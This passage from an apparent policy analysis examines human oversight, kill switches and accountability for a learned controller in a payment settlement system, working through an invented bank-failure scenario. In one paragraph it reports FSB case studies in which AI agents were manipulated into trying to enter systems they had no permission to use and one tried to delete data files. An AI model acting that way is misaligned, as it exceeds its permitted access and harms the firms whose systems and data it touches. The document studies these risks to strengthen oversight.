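Neither target would help much in the misread lull, because the other banks can wait only 25 minutes and the two-hour period never starts while the system keeps running. An overseer could still argue that a poor but permitted setting is a plausible source of operational risk, which the operator must then manage. The Bank of England comes closer to addressing the problem by expecting operators of important payment systems to set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption to a service that they consider tolerable. If an operator defined its tolerance in terms of late payments as well as hours of outage, it would have an official value for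 $T_{\text{harm}}$.

### Alerts within five seconds

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to monitor that trading in real time whenever they are sending orders. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk control function must do this. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event.

A payment operator that copied the five-second rule would first have to decide what counts as an event. Suppose Bank L normally sends 60 payments a minute, at random moments. In a twelve-hour day it sends 43,200, and the expected number of silences longer than $t$ seconds is

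$$43{,}200 \times e^{-t}$$

An alarm after 5 seconds of silence would go off about 290 times a day without any fault. A 15-second alarm would go off falsely about once in 76 days, and a 30-second alarm practically never. An operator could therefore define the event as 30 seconds without a payment and receive its alert 35 seconds after the failure. Real banks send payments in batches and slow down at lunchtime, so the threshold would have to be longer and differ between banks. The three minutes assumed earlier for a good alarm still look achievable.

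The regulation also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a strategy has been repeated a preset number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff switches it on again. The invented controller could similarly be limited to lengthening the gap once per hour without a person's agreement. That limit would have prevented the move from four minutes to eight at 11:12. Switching the controller off would have to return the gap to two minutes, since merely stopping it would leave the gap at four.

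Finally, firms must have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, though completed trades still stand. The nearest equivalent in a payment system would be withdrawing queued payments, which would leave settled payments unchanged.

America's Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, relies more on automatic blocks. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker has to control these checks itself, and its surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. Knight Capital, whose $2 million account limit triggered no block, was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule.

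Payment systems already do something similar by rejecting or queuing any payment that exceeds a bank's balance or limits. But both trading rules concern orders for securities. A bank that uses software to trade shares on European exchanges must be able to cancel the software's orders at once, but neither rule requires a kill switch for software that sends the bank's payments.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act imposes the most general legal duty of human oversight. Developers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must design them so that people can supervise them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also have a stop button, or a similar procedure, that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act requires that supervisors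 stay aware of automation bias, although instructions did not prevent it in the experiments described earlier.

A learned controller in a payment system probably falls outside these duties. In finance, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance. The list also covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, a term for which the Act refers to a separate directive. That directive classes internet exchanges and data centres as digital infrastructure but treats banking and financial market infrastructure as different sectors. A program that chooses the time between matching runs is also hard to describe as a safety component, which here means something that protects equipment or people and that the infrastructure can run without.

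The exclusion depends on how a system is used, not on who uses it, since public authorities must also follow the Act. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and the European Parliament and member states have since backed 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. An operator could adopt Article 14 voluntarily in the meantime. Its most useful phrase for a payment system is "safe state", because the designer has to decide what happens after somebody presses the stop button.

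### Which rules bind a central bank

The CPMI-IOSCO principles generally cover systems that central banks run, but they are not law by themselves. In the euro area, an ECB regulation makes the two-hour target a legal requirement for systemically important payment systems, including T2. The Federal Reserve applies the principles to Fedwire through its payment system risk policy. In Britain, the overseer inside the Bank of England supervises CHAPS without statutory powers, to the same standard as other important payment systems.

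| Rule | Whom it addresses | Main duty | Does it bind a central bank that runs a payment system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPMI-IOSCO principles | Payment systems and other market infrastructure | Plan to recover within two hours and settle the same day | Through the central bank's own policy, or through the ECB regulation |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Alerts within five seconds, kill function | No |
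| US Rule 15c3-5 | Brokers with access to exchanges | Automatic blocks on orders | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Design that lets people supervise, override and stop the system | Probably not for a settlement controller |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, exchanges and many other financial firms since January 2025, but it does not cover operators of payment systems.

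The strictest rules on automatic software therefore do not cover a central bank's controller, whose error would affect the most banks. One reason is that no central bank is known to have used such a controller, so legislators had no example to consider. Central banks can also add the missing rules faster than a legislature could, because they write most of the rules for their own systems. The Bank of England, for example, could add a five-second alert or a duty to test overrides to the CHAPS documents after consulting the banks.

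### When software must ask for approval

Regulators have written newer guidance with AI agents in mind. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities and central banks internationally, published the final text of its guidance on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the 12 voluntary practices, which include regular testing and monitoring, and human supervision in proportion to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use. The June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), states that the FSB's decisions create no legal obligations.

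Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB is calling on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must ask a person for approval, and to supervise higher-risk uses more intensively. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This warning fits the controller in the misread lull, which lengthened the gap during a bank failure to improve matching.

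The June draft gave a transaction above a certain size as one example of an action that needs approval, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). A size threshold suits a bank's cash-management agent but not a controller that sets the gap between matching runs, because changing the gap moves no money. An operator of this controller would need a trigger based on the setting or its effect, such as any gap longer than four minutes.

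The number of requests matters as much as the trigger. Suppose the controller changes the gap 200 times in a twelve-hour day. If a person had to approve every change, a request would arrive about every three and a half minutes. If only 1% of the changes met the trigger, a duty officer would get two requests a day and could examine them properly.

In the misread lull, the controller would send a request at 11:12 to lengthen the gap from four minutes to eight. An officer who looked only at the system-wide totals would see the same ordinary lull and probably approve. An officer who also saw each bank's payments, or who was still checking when Bank L telephoned at 11:15, would refuse. Approval therefore adds protection only if the officer has information that the software lacks. The operator must also decide what happens if nobody answers, and the safest default is to return to the fixed gap.

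*全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news article based partly on a law firm's analysis, describes two other ideas in the final text that fit payment systems well. The first, "least agency", means giving an agent only the powers and access its task requires. Under least agency, the invented controller could change the gap but not the ceiling on the gap, the banks' limits or its own alarms. The second idea is that each agent should have a unique identifier, so that records distinguish its actions from those of people. Aave's public ledger lacked this distinction.

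Tests at a large life insurance company showed why least agency matters in practice. People could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's description of the FSB's case studies.

National regulators are taking a similar approach. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on AI risk in October 2026. Its consultation draft, from November 2025, proposed that financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. The rating would determine how strict the controls, including human oversight, have to be. A gap controller might rate low on complexity but would rate very high on impact. The guidelines address the institutions that the authority supervises, although it also runs Singapore's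 system for large payments. Britain's FCA set out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November.

### Whether people can approve every action

Some senior regulators doubt that human approval can remain the main safeguard. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her speech *Agents of change* that a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). She was talking about agents that trade in markets or shop for consumers, and suggested that they may require more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. A month earlier, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered retaining overall accountability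 more important than keeping a human in the loop.

The arithmetic supports Breeden where the software makes many small decisions. 葉 reports that one large bank in the FSB's case studies uses an agent system to monitor more than 80 million trading signals a day, or over 900 a second. Payments are less frequent, but there are still too many for one person to check individually. If Bank L sends 60 payments a minute and accounts for a fifth of the total, the whole system handles 300 a minute. A person who needed ten seconds to check each one could approve six a minute, so the operator would need 50 people on duty at once.

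By contrast, people could approve two hundred changes a day to a core setting, and could easily approve two. But their approval might not improve the decisions, since the planners and buyers who reviewed every recommendation changed too many of them. The FSB's triggers are compatible with Breeden's view because, under them, people approve some actions and the software handles the rest.

The Bank of England has also heard doubts from the AI consortium it runs with the FCA, whose members come mostly from banks, technology companies and universities. Members speak for themselves, and their views do not indicate official policy. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members at the February 2026 meeting expected the human in the loop to come under strain as firms move AI from the back office to markets. They also discussed whether "human in the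 loop" needs a single definition across sectors. One member wanted to avoid sector-specific definitions because the same suppliers sell to several sectors.

A bank could truthfully say it has a human in the loop if a cash manager approves each payment, approves a strategy every morning, or approves only exceptions. In the invented case, the bank would respond at very different speeds under these three arrangements.

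### Monitoring the parts as well as the output

One consortium member suggested that errors may become so numerous and varied that people struggle to detect them, and that firms may need to monitor an AI system's individual components in real time instead of its outputs. A controller's output is the gap it chooses. Its components include its data feeds, its forecast of arrivals and the calculation that turns the forecast into a gap.

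Monitoring of this kind would have exposed the mismatch between the two linked numbers in Aave's price cap. It would also catch a frozen data feed, which might leave the controller setting gaps that look normal but are based on outdated market data.

This monitoring would have found nothing in the misread lull, because the controller's data were accurate and its calculation worked as designed. No component had the information that all the lost payments came from one bank. An operator therefore needs a third kind of monitoring, which checks the state of the payment system with data that the controller does not use.

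Components are also harder to monitor when the operator rents them. Consortium members noted that firms have limited control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. A bank that monitors the parts of a rented language model may find that one has changed since the bank set its alarm thresholds. One remedy is a contract that requires notice of updates and lets the customer keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one.

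### When stopping is safer than continuing

Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, called for a kill switch in September 2026. In June, Breeden had asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Some consortium members had warned in February that kill switches could disrupt critical functions, for example if shutting off a system also impeded payments across the financial system.

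Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear what the switch stops.

| What staff switch off | What continues | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's learned controller | All settlement, with a fixed two-minute gap | The benefit of the controller |
| One bank's cash-management software | The bank still receives money but sends only what its staff release | Other banks may run short |
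| The matching runs | Urgent payments | Non-urgent payments wait, and banks need more liquidity |
| The whole settlement system | Nothing, apart from any emergency channel | All payments wait |

Let $p$ be the probability that the controller is at fault, $H$ the harm per minute if it is and continues to run, and $F$ the cost per minute of the stopped state. If a stop ends the harm, staff should choose it when

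$$pH > F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{F}{H}$$

In the hypothetical case, the faulty controller delays £100 million of payments a minute. Suppose that using a fixed gap instead would delay an extra £2 million a minute on a normal day, because the controller usually matches payments better. Staff should switch the controller off as soon as they think the chance that it is at fault is above 2%. Stopping the whole system would delay £1 billion a minute, ten times as much as the fault does, so it would be wrong even if they were certain of the fault.

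The switch can be automatic if the share of real alarms exceeds the 2% threshold. With the basic monitor described earlier, only 0.12% of alarms were real, so switching off the controller at every alarm would lose more than it saved. With fewer checks and a lower false-alarm rate, 11% were real, and an automatic return to the fixed gap would be worthwhile. These figures depend on an invented value of $F$. An operator could measure the real value by running the fixed gap on some days and the controller on others.

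Halting the whole system makes sense when continuing would do more harm than delaying payments. Suppose a fault makes the system send £50 million of payments a minute twice, and banks never recover 2% of the duplicates. They lose £1 million a minute, or £30 million in half an hour. A half-hour halt would delay £30 billion of payments by an average of 15 minutes if the backlog clears at once, which would cost about £43,000 at an interest rate of 5% a year.

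Interest is the smallest cost of a halt. The large costs come when payments miss a deadline, as pensions and wages in Greece and Austria did in February 2025. A half-hour halt that might cause no missed deadlines at 11:00 could cause many just before closing. The operator's instructions for a halt should therefore depend on the time of day and state how late the system can stay open.

The consortium's objection is strongest for the second row of the table. Switching off a bank's payment software puts it in the same position as Bank L at 11:00. If the bank normally accounts for a fifth of all payments, its staff have about 25 minutes to start sending payments another way before the other banks stop waiting for them.

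The time is shorter if several banks use the same software and switch it off together. If those banks account for 60% of payments by value, and banks pay one another in proportion to their size, the remaining banks send £400 million a minute, of which 60%, or £240 million, goes to banks that send nothing back. In the Bank L case, banks with 80% of payments could afford to lose £5 billion, so banks with 40% could afford to lose about £2.5 billion, which would last a little over ten minutes.

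Stephen T, an individual who responded to the FSB's consultation, warned that if AI agents move criminal money through many institutions at machine speed, the institutions' automatic defences may freeze assets and cut connections at the same time. This could strain liquidity or settlement even if each institution follows its own rules correctly.

A trading firm's kill switch rarely deprives other firms of money in this way. For a bank's payment software, the safe state is to keep making payments under a simple rule, such as putting every non-urgent payment into the central queue as soon as it is due. A complete block on outgoing payments should be a separate control, for cases such as theft, where the payments cause the harm. A bank that used the block would have to warn the operator immediately so that others could stop paying that bank.

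Consortium members discussed how AI agents may shorten decision times so much that escalation to a manager, and even kill switches and circuit breakers, come too late. The wrongful liquidations at Aave, for example, happened too quickly for a person to prevent them with a switch. Members of another working group suggested automatic controls for risky uses, such as circuit breakers that firms define in advance.

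### What firms report about autonomy

In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024, three-quarters of the 118 financial firms in Britain that responded said they already used AI. The firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but that only 2% were fully autonomous. Operators of market infrastructure were the least likely to use AI, with 57% of those that responded saying they did.

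The 2% is a share of uses, not decisions, so a system that screens 80 million signals a day counts the same as a program that summarises one report a week. Firms also judged for themselves how much human involvement each use had. A use in which staff accept every recommendation after a glance would not count as fully autonomous, although the experiments on automation bias suggest that the person may add little. Of the firms, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, often because another company had built it.

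The survey is also two years old and predates most of today's agents. More recent accounts still describe autonomous AI as used mainly for low-risk work. In June 2026, Breeden cited evidence that trading firms mostly used it for operational tasks such as research, and warned that this could change quickly. Consortium members likewise suggested that current uses tend to be lower-risk and lower-return, and that firms may move to riskier ones over time. But the FSB's case studies include an agent system that already drives 75% of a large bank's rules against card fraud, so the move to riskier uses has begun in at least one area close to payments.

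### What central banks report about fallbacks

OMFIF, a research group for central banks, and the technology company Giesecke+Devrient surveyed 25 central banks and published the results on 1 December 2026. *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026) reports that more than 70% thought losing their country's largest payment provider for a full day would seriously endanger financial stability. For 92% of the banks, offline payments were unavailable or existed only in limited or proprietary forms.

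With only 25 respondents, each central bank counts for about four percentage points. Some probably skipped questions, because the article says 71% wanted public intervention on offline payments, and 17 of 25 banks would be 68% while 18 would be 72%. Giesecke+Devrient sells technology for offline payments, so it has an interest in the result. The answers are the central banks' own judgements of a hypothetical outage, and nobody has compared them with a real one.

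Offline payments are a fallback for shoppers whose card or phone has no connection. They would not help one bank pay another £100 million. Tronco notes that some products sold as offline can record a purchase without a connection but need one later to complete settlement, so they delay the load on a central system but still depend on it. Staff at the Federal Reserve found no fully offline digital payment system in regular use in 2024. The survey is therefore little evidence about whether a real-time gross settlement system could run without its learned controller, which is much easier than running without electricity or a network.

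For the settlement system, Breeden asked whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning empty computers. The questions were about cyberattacks, but they also apply to a controller. If attackers had altered its software, a backup copy might contain the same alteration, as T2's crisis managers feared with their database. A fixed gap that staff can set on separate equipment would avoid this problem.

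Overseers could collect better evidence than either survey provides. The CPMI-IOSCO principles already require operators to test their recovery plans. An overseer could ask how long staff took in the last test to get from the alarm to the first payment under the fallback, and what share of the day's payments went through.

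## Who answers when a learned controller is wrong

Records of such tests would also help after a failure, when banks that lost money want to know who was at fault. No court or regulator has publicly decided this for a learned controller in a payment system. British law is the best place to look for an answer, because it makes named managers responsible for parts of a bank and because British judges have ruled on the nickel case.

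### Six candidates

In the case of the misread lull, the controller makes its second wrong change at 11:12. By the time staff finish responding at 11:32, £2.8 billion of payments are late. Six people or institutions might have to answer for that.

| Candidate | What they knew by 11:12 | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officer | System-wide totals, which looked like a lull | The gap, once a senior manager agreed |
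| Manager who approved the controller | That its training records contained no long failure at a large bank | The alarms, the ten-minute ceiling, and who may override |
| Board | That the operator used a learned controller, and its main risks | Whether to use it, and the budget for staff and tests |
| Supplier | How it had trained and tested the software | The training data and the inputs |
| Bank L | That its payments had stopped | Its backup systems and the time of its call |
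| Overseer | What the operator had reported about the controller | The conditions for putting it into service |

Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act or omission. Here is the effect of changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Response complete | Late payments avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Bank L calls after 5 minutes instead of 15 | 11:22 | £1.0 billion |
| The duty officer finds the cause in 5 minutes instead of 10 | 11:27 | £0.5 billion |
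| The manager lets the duty officer override without asking | 11:27 | £0.5 billion |
| The manager orders an alarm on each bank's outgoing payments | 11:20 | £1.2 billion |
| The supplier trains the controller to recognise a bank failure | Gap never lengthens | £2.8 billion |

The reductions in delay add up to £6 billion, more than twice the actual delay, because several of these changes would have prevented the same late payments. The test shows who could have reduced the delay, but not how much of the blame each party bears.

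Other banks would have sent most of the £6.4 billion stuck at Bank L even with a fixed gap, so the controller did not cause that loss.

### Staff, managers and suppliers

The duty officer is least to blame, because the screen showed a lull and the officer needed permission to act. English law generally makes employers liable for their staff's carelessness at work, so a bank seeking compensation would sue the system operator. The officer would answer to the operator under the employment contract.

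The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, sets the main rules for managers at commercial banks. Regulators approve the people in the most senior roles, and each person has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can fine the manager in charge of that area, but must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

This test suits learned software because it doesn't require the manager to have predicted the error. A manager who knew that the training records contained no long bank failure, but ordered neither a simulation nor an alarm, would struggle to show that they had taken reasonable steps. A manager who had simulated a dozen kinds of bank failure would have a good defence, even if the trouble came from a kind they hadn't simulated.

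Relying on a supplier is a weak defence. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The PRA found that he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready.

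The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, sets out how banks should manage the risk that a model is wrong. It applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. They should keep a list of their models, rank them by risk, have independent staff validate them, and restrict the use of any that perform badly. They should also do this for models they buy, and make one senior manager accountable for the whole framework.

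If Bank L used learned software to manage its cash, the software would probably count as a model. How SS1/23 applies to language models is less clear. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium have discussed how it applies to prompts and to retrieval layers, which fetch documents for a model to use. If a prompt is part of the model, rewording it could require validating the model again.

A British law specific to AI is unlikely to fill such gaps soon. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the FCA does not intend to write AI-specific rules and will rely on existing ones. It advises firms to be ready to show evidence of how their AI governance works in practice.

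The supplier's liability depends mostly on its contract. Suppose the contract caps damages at one year's fee, £2 million. If the lull cost the operator £10 million in claims and repairs, the operator would bear £8 million of that, even if the supplier was entirely at fault. A duty to disclose gaps in the training data might be worth more to the operator than a higher cap, because it could prevent the failure.

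Bank L would have complied with the notice rule by calling within 15 minutes of becoming aware of its fault, but it would still have to explain the outage to the operator and the PRA. A faster call would have prevented £1 billion of payment delays, so an operator that introduces a fast controller should shorten the notice period or stop relying on phone calls to detect faults.

### Whether these rules reach a central bank

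Neither the Senior Managers Regime nor SS1/23 applies to the Bank of England as operator of CHAPS, because the PRA does not supervise the Bank. The Bank has chosen to apply the regime's main principles to its senior staff. Its annual report for 2024/25 names Victoria Cleland, then executive director for payments, as chair of the board that runs the system. The public therefore knows who is in charge, but no outside regulator could fine the chair over a faulty controller.

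Banks would also find it hard to recover their losses. Section 244 of the Banking Act 2009 protects the Bank of England and its staff from claims for damages when it acts as a monetary authority, unless it acts in bad faith or breaches the Human Rights Act. This protection probably covers running the main settlement system, though no court has tested this with a learned controller.

Officials are given immunity because they might hesitate in a crisis if they feared a lawsuit. That is a good reason to protect an override at 11:15, but a weaker reason to protect the decision to install the controller, which managers spent months making. A legislature could grant immunity for the override and not for the installation.

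Banks in the euro area can recover slightly more. The ECB's guideline on its TARGET system, which includes T2, makes the central banks liable for fraud and gross negligence. For ordinary negligence, they owe at most the amount of the payment and the interest on it. A compensation scheme also covers technical faults that stop a payment from settling on the same day. It pays interest and a fee of €50 for the first late payment to a given recipient, €25 for each of the next four, and €12.50 for each one after that.

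A bank with 100 late payments to one recipient would receive €1,337.50 in fees. In the misread lull, it would receive nothing if all the payments settled by the evening, even if one had missed an important deadline at noon.

### One institution as operator and overseer

The overseer could have required an alarm on each bank's payments before the controller went into service. Whether it would have depends partly on its independence. The Bank of England's *Real-Time Gross Settlement (RTGS) system and CHAPS Annual Report 2021/22* explains that the Bank's operators and supervisors have separate governance and report to different deputy governors.

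But both deputies work under the same governor, and a finding against CHAPS would embarrass the whole institution. The overseer also has no statutory powers over CHAPS, and a fine would only move money within the Bank. In a letter to the Chancellor, the Bank of England says its role as a regulator of market infrastructure is to support useful new technology while taking account of the risks. An overseer with that role might be reluctant to block a controller that its colleagues had spent years developing.

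The arrangement also has advantages. The Bank's supervisors can easily get information from the operator, and few outsiders know as much about settlement as they do. An outside regulator would need years to build the same expertise for a single system.

The Bank of England already faces some outside scrutiny. It publishes assessments of its own system, such as the *RTGS and CHAPS 2023 PFMI self-assessment*, and it hired Deloitte to review the 2014 outage. Parliament's Treasury Committee can question officials, and has criticised the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank for a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that all three disagreed, replying that existing rules already apply. However, the main rules on personal accountability do not bind the Bank as an operator. The Bank could close part of this gap by agreeing in advance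 to have an outside reviewer investigate any serious controller failure and publish the findings.

### The nickel fine

The London Metal Exchange also has two roles, running a market and regulating trading on it. Unlike CHAPS, it has an outside regulator that can punish it, as Freshfields' *Regulating regulators* points out. That regulator, the FCA, fined it £9,245,900 in March 2025.

The fine had two legal grounds. The exchange's controls were not good enough to keep trading orderly under severe stress, mainly because the staff who watched the market had not learned when to call a manager. The exchange had also failed to write down and publish its policies on the price bands, including when staff could suspend them.

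To set the fine, the FCA started with 10% of the exchange's relevant revenue of £146.8 million. It judged the failures moderately serious because the exchange had not profited from them or acted deliberately or recklessly. The FCA counted inaccurate answers against the exchange, which did not disclose the suspended bands until 19 May 2022, although the FCA had asked about them directly on 6 April. It gave more weight to the independent review and later improvements, so it took off 10%. It then reduced the remainder by 30% because the exchange settled early.

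The notice penalises the exchange but no individual. According to the notice, the two people on duty in Hong Kong did what they had been trained to do. If a payment operator's duty officer raised a ceiling to silence an alarm, the operator could expect similar questions about its training and written procedure.

### The rulings on cancelled trades

Traders who lost profits took the exchange to court. Elliott's investment funds claimed about $456 million and the trading firm Jane Street about $15 million, but both lost in the High Court (*Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange*, 2023). Elliott appealed and lost again in the Court of Appeal (*Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange*, 2024). In January 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, and three other groups of traders then dropped their claims, according to the London Metal Exchange's *Judicial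 review*.

An exchange has a statutory immunity much like the Bank of England's, so Elliott could win damages only by showing that the exchange had breached its human rights, in this case the right to property. The Court of Appeal ruled that there was no breach, because the exchange's rules had always allowed it to cancel trades in exceptional cases, and Elliott's rights were subject to that power.

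Elliott also argued that the chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, should have investigated before he cancelled the trades, and that he did not know staff had suspended the bands. The judges accepted that he did not know, but held that he had enough information to conclude that the market was disorderly, since the price had risen enormously and no economic or political news explained it. He had no time to look for the cause, and knowing about the bands could not sensibly have changed his decision.

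The Court of Appeal was stricter about fairness than the High Court, which had given the exchange wide discretion over whom to consult. The appeal judges held that a court must decide for itself whether the procedure was fair, and found that it was. An open meeting with traders would have taken most of the day. The exchange had also warned at 08:15 that it might reverse trades, nearly four hours before it announced the cancellation.

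*London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023) quotes Jane Street's view that an exchange should cancel trades only after "rigorous analysis". Jane Street had a point, and the courts did not fully answer it. They asked whether the decision to cancel the trades was lawful and rational, which is a lower standard than whether it was the best one available.

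For a payment operator, the fine and the rulings together suggest that an official who stops something in an emergency, without a full diagnosis, is fairly safe legally if the rules already grant the power to do so. The institution may still be held responsible for being badly prepared for the emergency. The managers' ignorance of the suspended bands did not make the cancellation unlawful, but the training and escalation failures behind that ignorance contributed to the fine.

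The rulings are relevant to lesser steps, such as resetting a gap, holding the queue or blocking payments to one bank. They do not help an operator reverse payments, because settlement finality rules that out and the banks have never agreed to anything like the exchange's power to cancel. An operator should write the lesser powers into its rulebook and warn the banks as soon as it considers using them.

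The rulings also concern a person's decision, so judges could examine what Chamberlain knew and why he acted. A learned controller has no reasons that a court could examine in the same way. A court would probably look instead at the people who chose, tested and limited it.

### Accountability without approval of every action

Alexander reported in May 2026 that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. The misread lull supports their view. An officer who saw only the system-wide totals would probably have approved the eight-minute gap, but the manager who chose the alarms could have prevented the harm.

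The FSB's guidance is consistent with this view. According to the law firm Freshfields, it describes six forms of human oversight, including approval of every decision and human review of exceptions only. It also expects senior managers to set clear boundaries for the use of AI and to provide enough staff and money. An officer who approves a request can decide only that request and has no control over those boundaries or resources.

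In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The paper's main examples are the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

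A later case seemed to fit the pattern. In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The warning applies most clearly to the human in the loop. If the log shows that the duty officer approved the eight-minute gap, investigators can start with that officer, even though the officer added nothing to the decision. The warning also applies to overall accountability. A bank could appoint a senior manager to answer for software that the manager neither understands nor has the authority to switch off, and the manager would then take the blame despite having no more control than the duty officer.

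The person nearest to a failure is sometimes at fault. American investigators found that the driver in Uber's Tempe crash had been looking at a phone for much of the trip, and they named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about their complacency. A rule for assigning responsibility therefore needs to allow for fault by both the person on duty and the company.

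Elish works from a few well-known accidents, so it is also hard to say how common the pattern is. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) offer some experimental support, finding that people blamed a human driver more than an automated car when both had made mistakes. The nickel fine suggests that regulators with time to investigate may assign blame better than the public does.

The practical answer is to hold people responsible only for what they can control. An operator could require that anyone named as accountable for a controller be able to set its limits, delay its launch and turn it off.

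### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*, that nobody is responsible for some of the harm done by machines that keep learning. People normally hold someone responsible only if that person could foresee what would happen and had some control over it, but such a machine may follow rules that its makers did not write and cannot predict. He concluded that society must either give up these machines or accept that harm. One of his examples is a lift that learns how people move around a building and one day strands a group of executives.

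The hypothetical controller resembles that lift. Nobody programmed it to treat a bank failure as a lull, and no test had produced that result. The supplier could say the operator chose the records, the manager could say the tests went well, and the duty officer could point to what the screen showed.

Critics reply that Matthias asks for too much foresight. The manager could foresee that a controller might misjudge a situation missing from its records, though not that there would be an eight-minute gap at 11:12 that day. People are often responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. The reply is strong here because bank failures are an obvious thing to test, but it would be weaker for a fault that no competent tester would have thought of.

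Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that people hold one another responsible in several ways, not all of which depend on control over the outcome. An operator can owe the banks an explanation and a repair even if no manager deserves blame. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) take a middle position. They divide the problem into four gaps that each need their own remedy: gaps in blame, explanation to those affected, public accountability, and people's awareness of their duty to prevent harm.

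The law can also compensate people without finding anyone to blame, as it does when employers pay for their employees' mistakes. But a central bank's immunity may rule out even this kind of compensation. Whatever philosophers conclude about responsibility for learning machines, the banks in the misread lull might go uncompensated because Parliament protected the operator.

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, September 2026), a paper from researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, treats the gap as a problem of organisation. It reports a simulation of 200 programs that assess loan applicants. Each program passes its own check for equal treatment throughout, yet the difference in approval rates between two equally creditworthy groups grows from 5 to 41 percentage points. No program's owner would have a failed check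 to answer for. The same is true of the misread lull, because every gap is within its permitted range.

The paper notes that nobody can rely on checking in advance that a group decision process has no responsibility gaps. Earlier work proved that this problem is Π₃-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. The paper therefore proposes a named owner for each control. Business managers would own the software and its results, a separate risk department would challenge them, internal auditors would check both, and the board would remain accountable for how much risk the bank takes. In the case of the misread lull, somebody would be responsible for the total delay across all banks as well as for the controller's settings.

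### Records for a later review

Naming the people responsible is of little use if nobody can later find out what happened. Investigators could use each type of record to answer a different question about the misread lull.

| Record | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|
| Software version | Whether this was the version that staff had tested |
| Inputs | Whether the totals were correct, and whether they covered individual banks |
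| Settings and limits | When each gap took effect, and who had set the ceiling at ten minutes |
| Alarms | Which alarms sounded, when, and on whose screen |
| Overrides | Who reset the gap, who approved it, and when the change took effect |
| Reasons | What the officer and manager believed when they acted |

With the first three, a reviewer could rerun the same software on the same inputs and check whether it chose eight minutes again. They could then add Bank L's payments to the inputs, or try a lower ceiling, and see what would have changed. If the controller makes random choices, the log must also contain the starting values for its random number generator. If it learns during the day, the operator has to save a copy of the controller each time its rule changes.

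A bank that rents a language model may be unable to rerun a decision, because the supplier can withdraw the version that made it. The bank would then have only the recorded inputs and answers. A contract could require the supplier to keep old versions available for reviewers.

The records should also show what was on the duty officer's screen. Otherwise, a reviewer who knows about Bank L's failure may assume the officer could have known too. Staff should write down their reasons at the time, in a sentence or two, since memories change once people know the outcome. They may write less honestly if they expect punishment, so the operator should say beforehand that it will not discipline anyone for a reasonable mistake.

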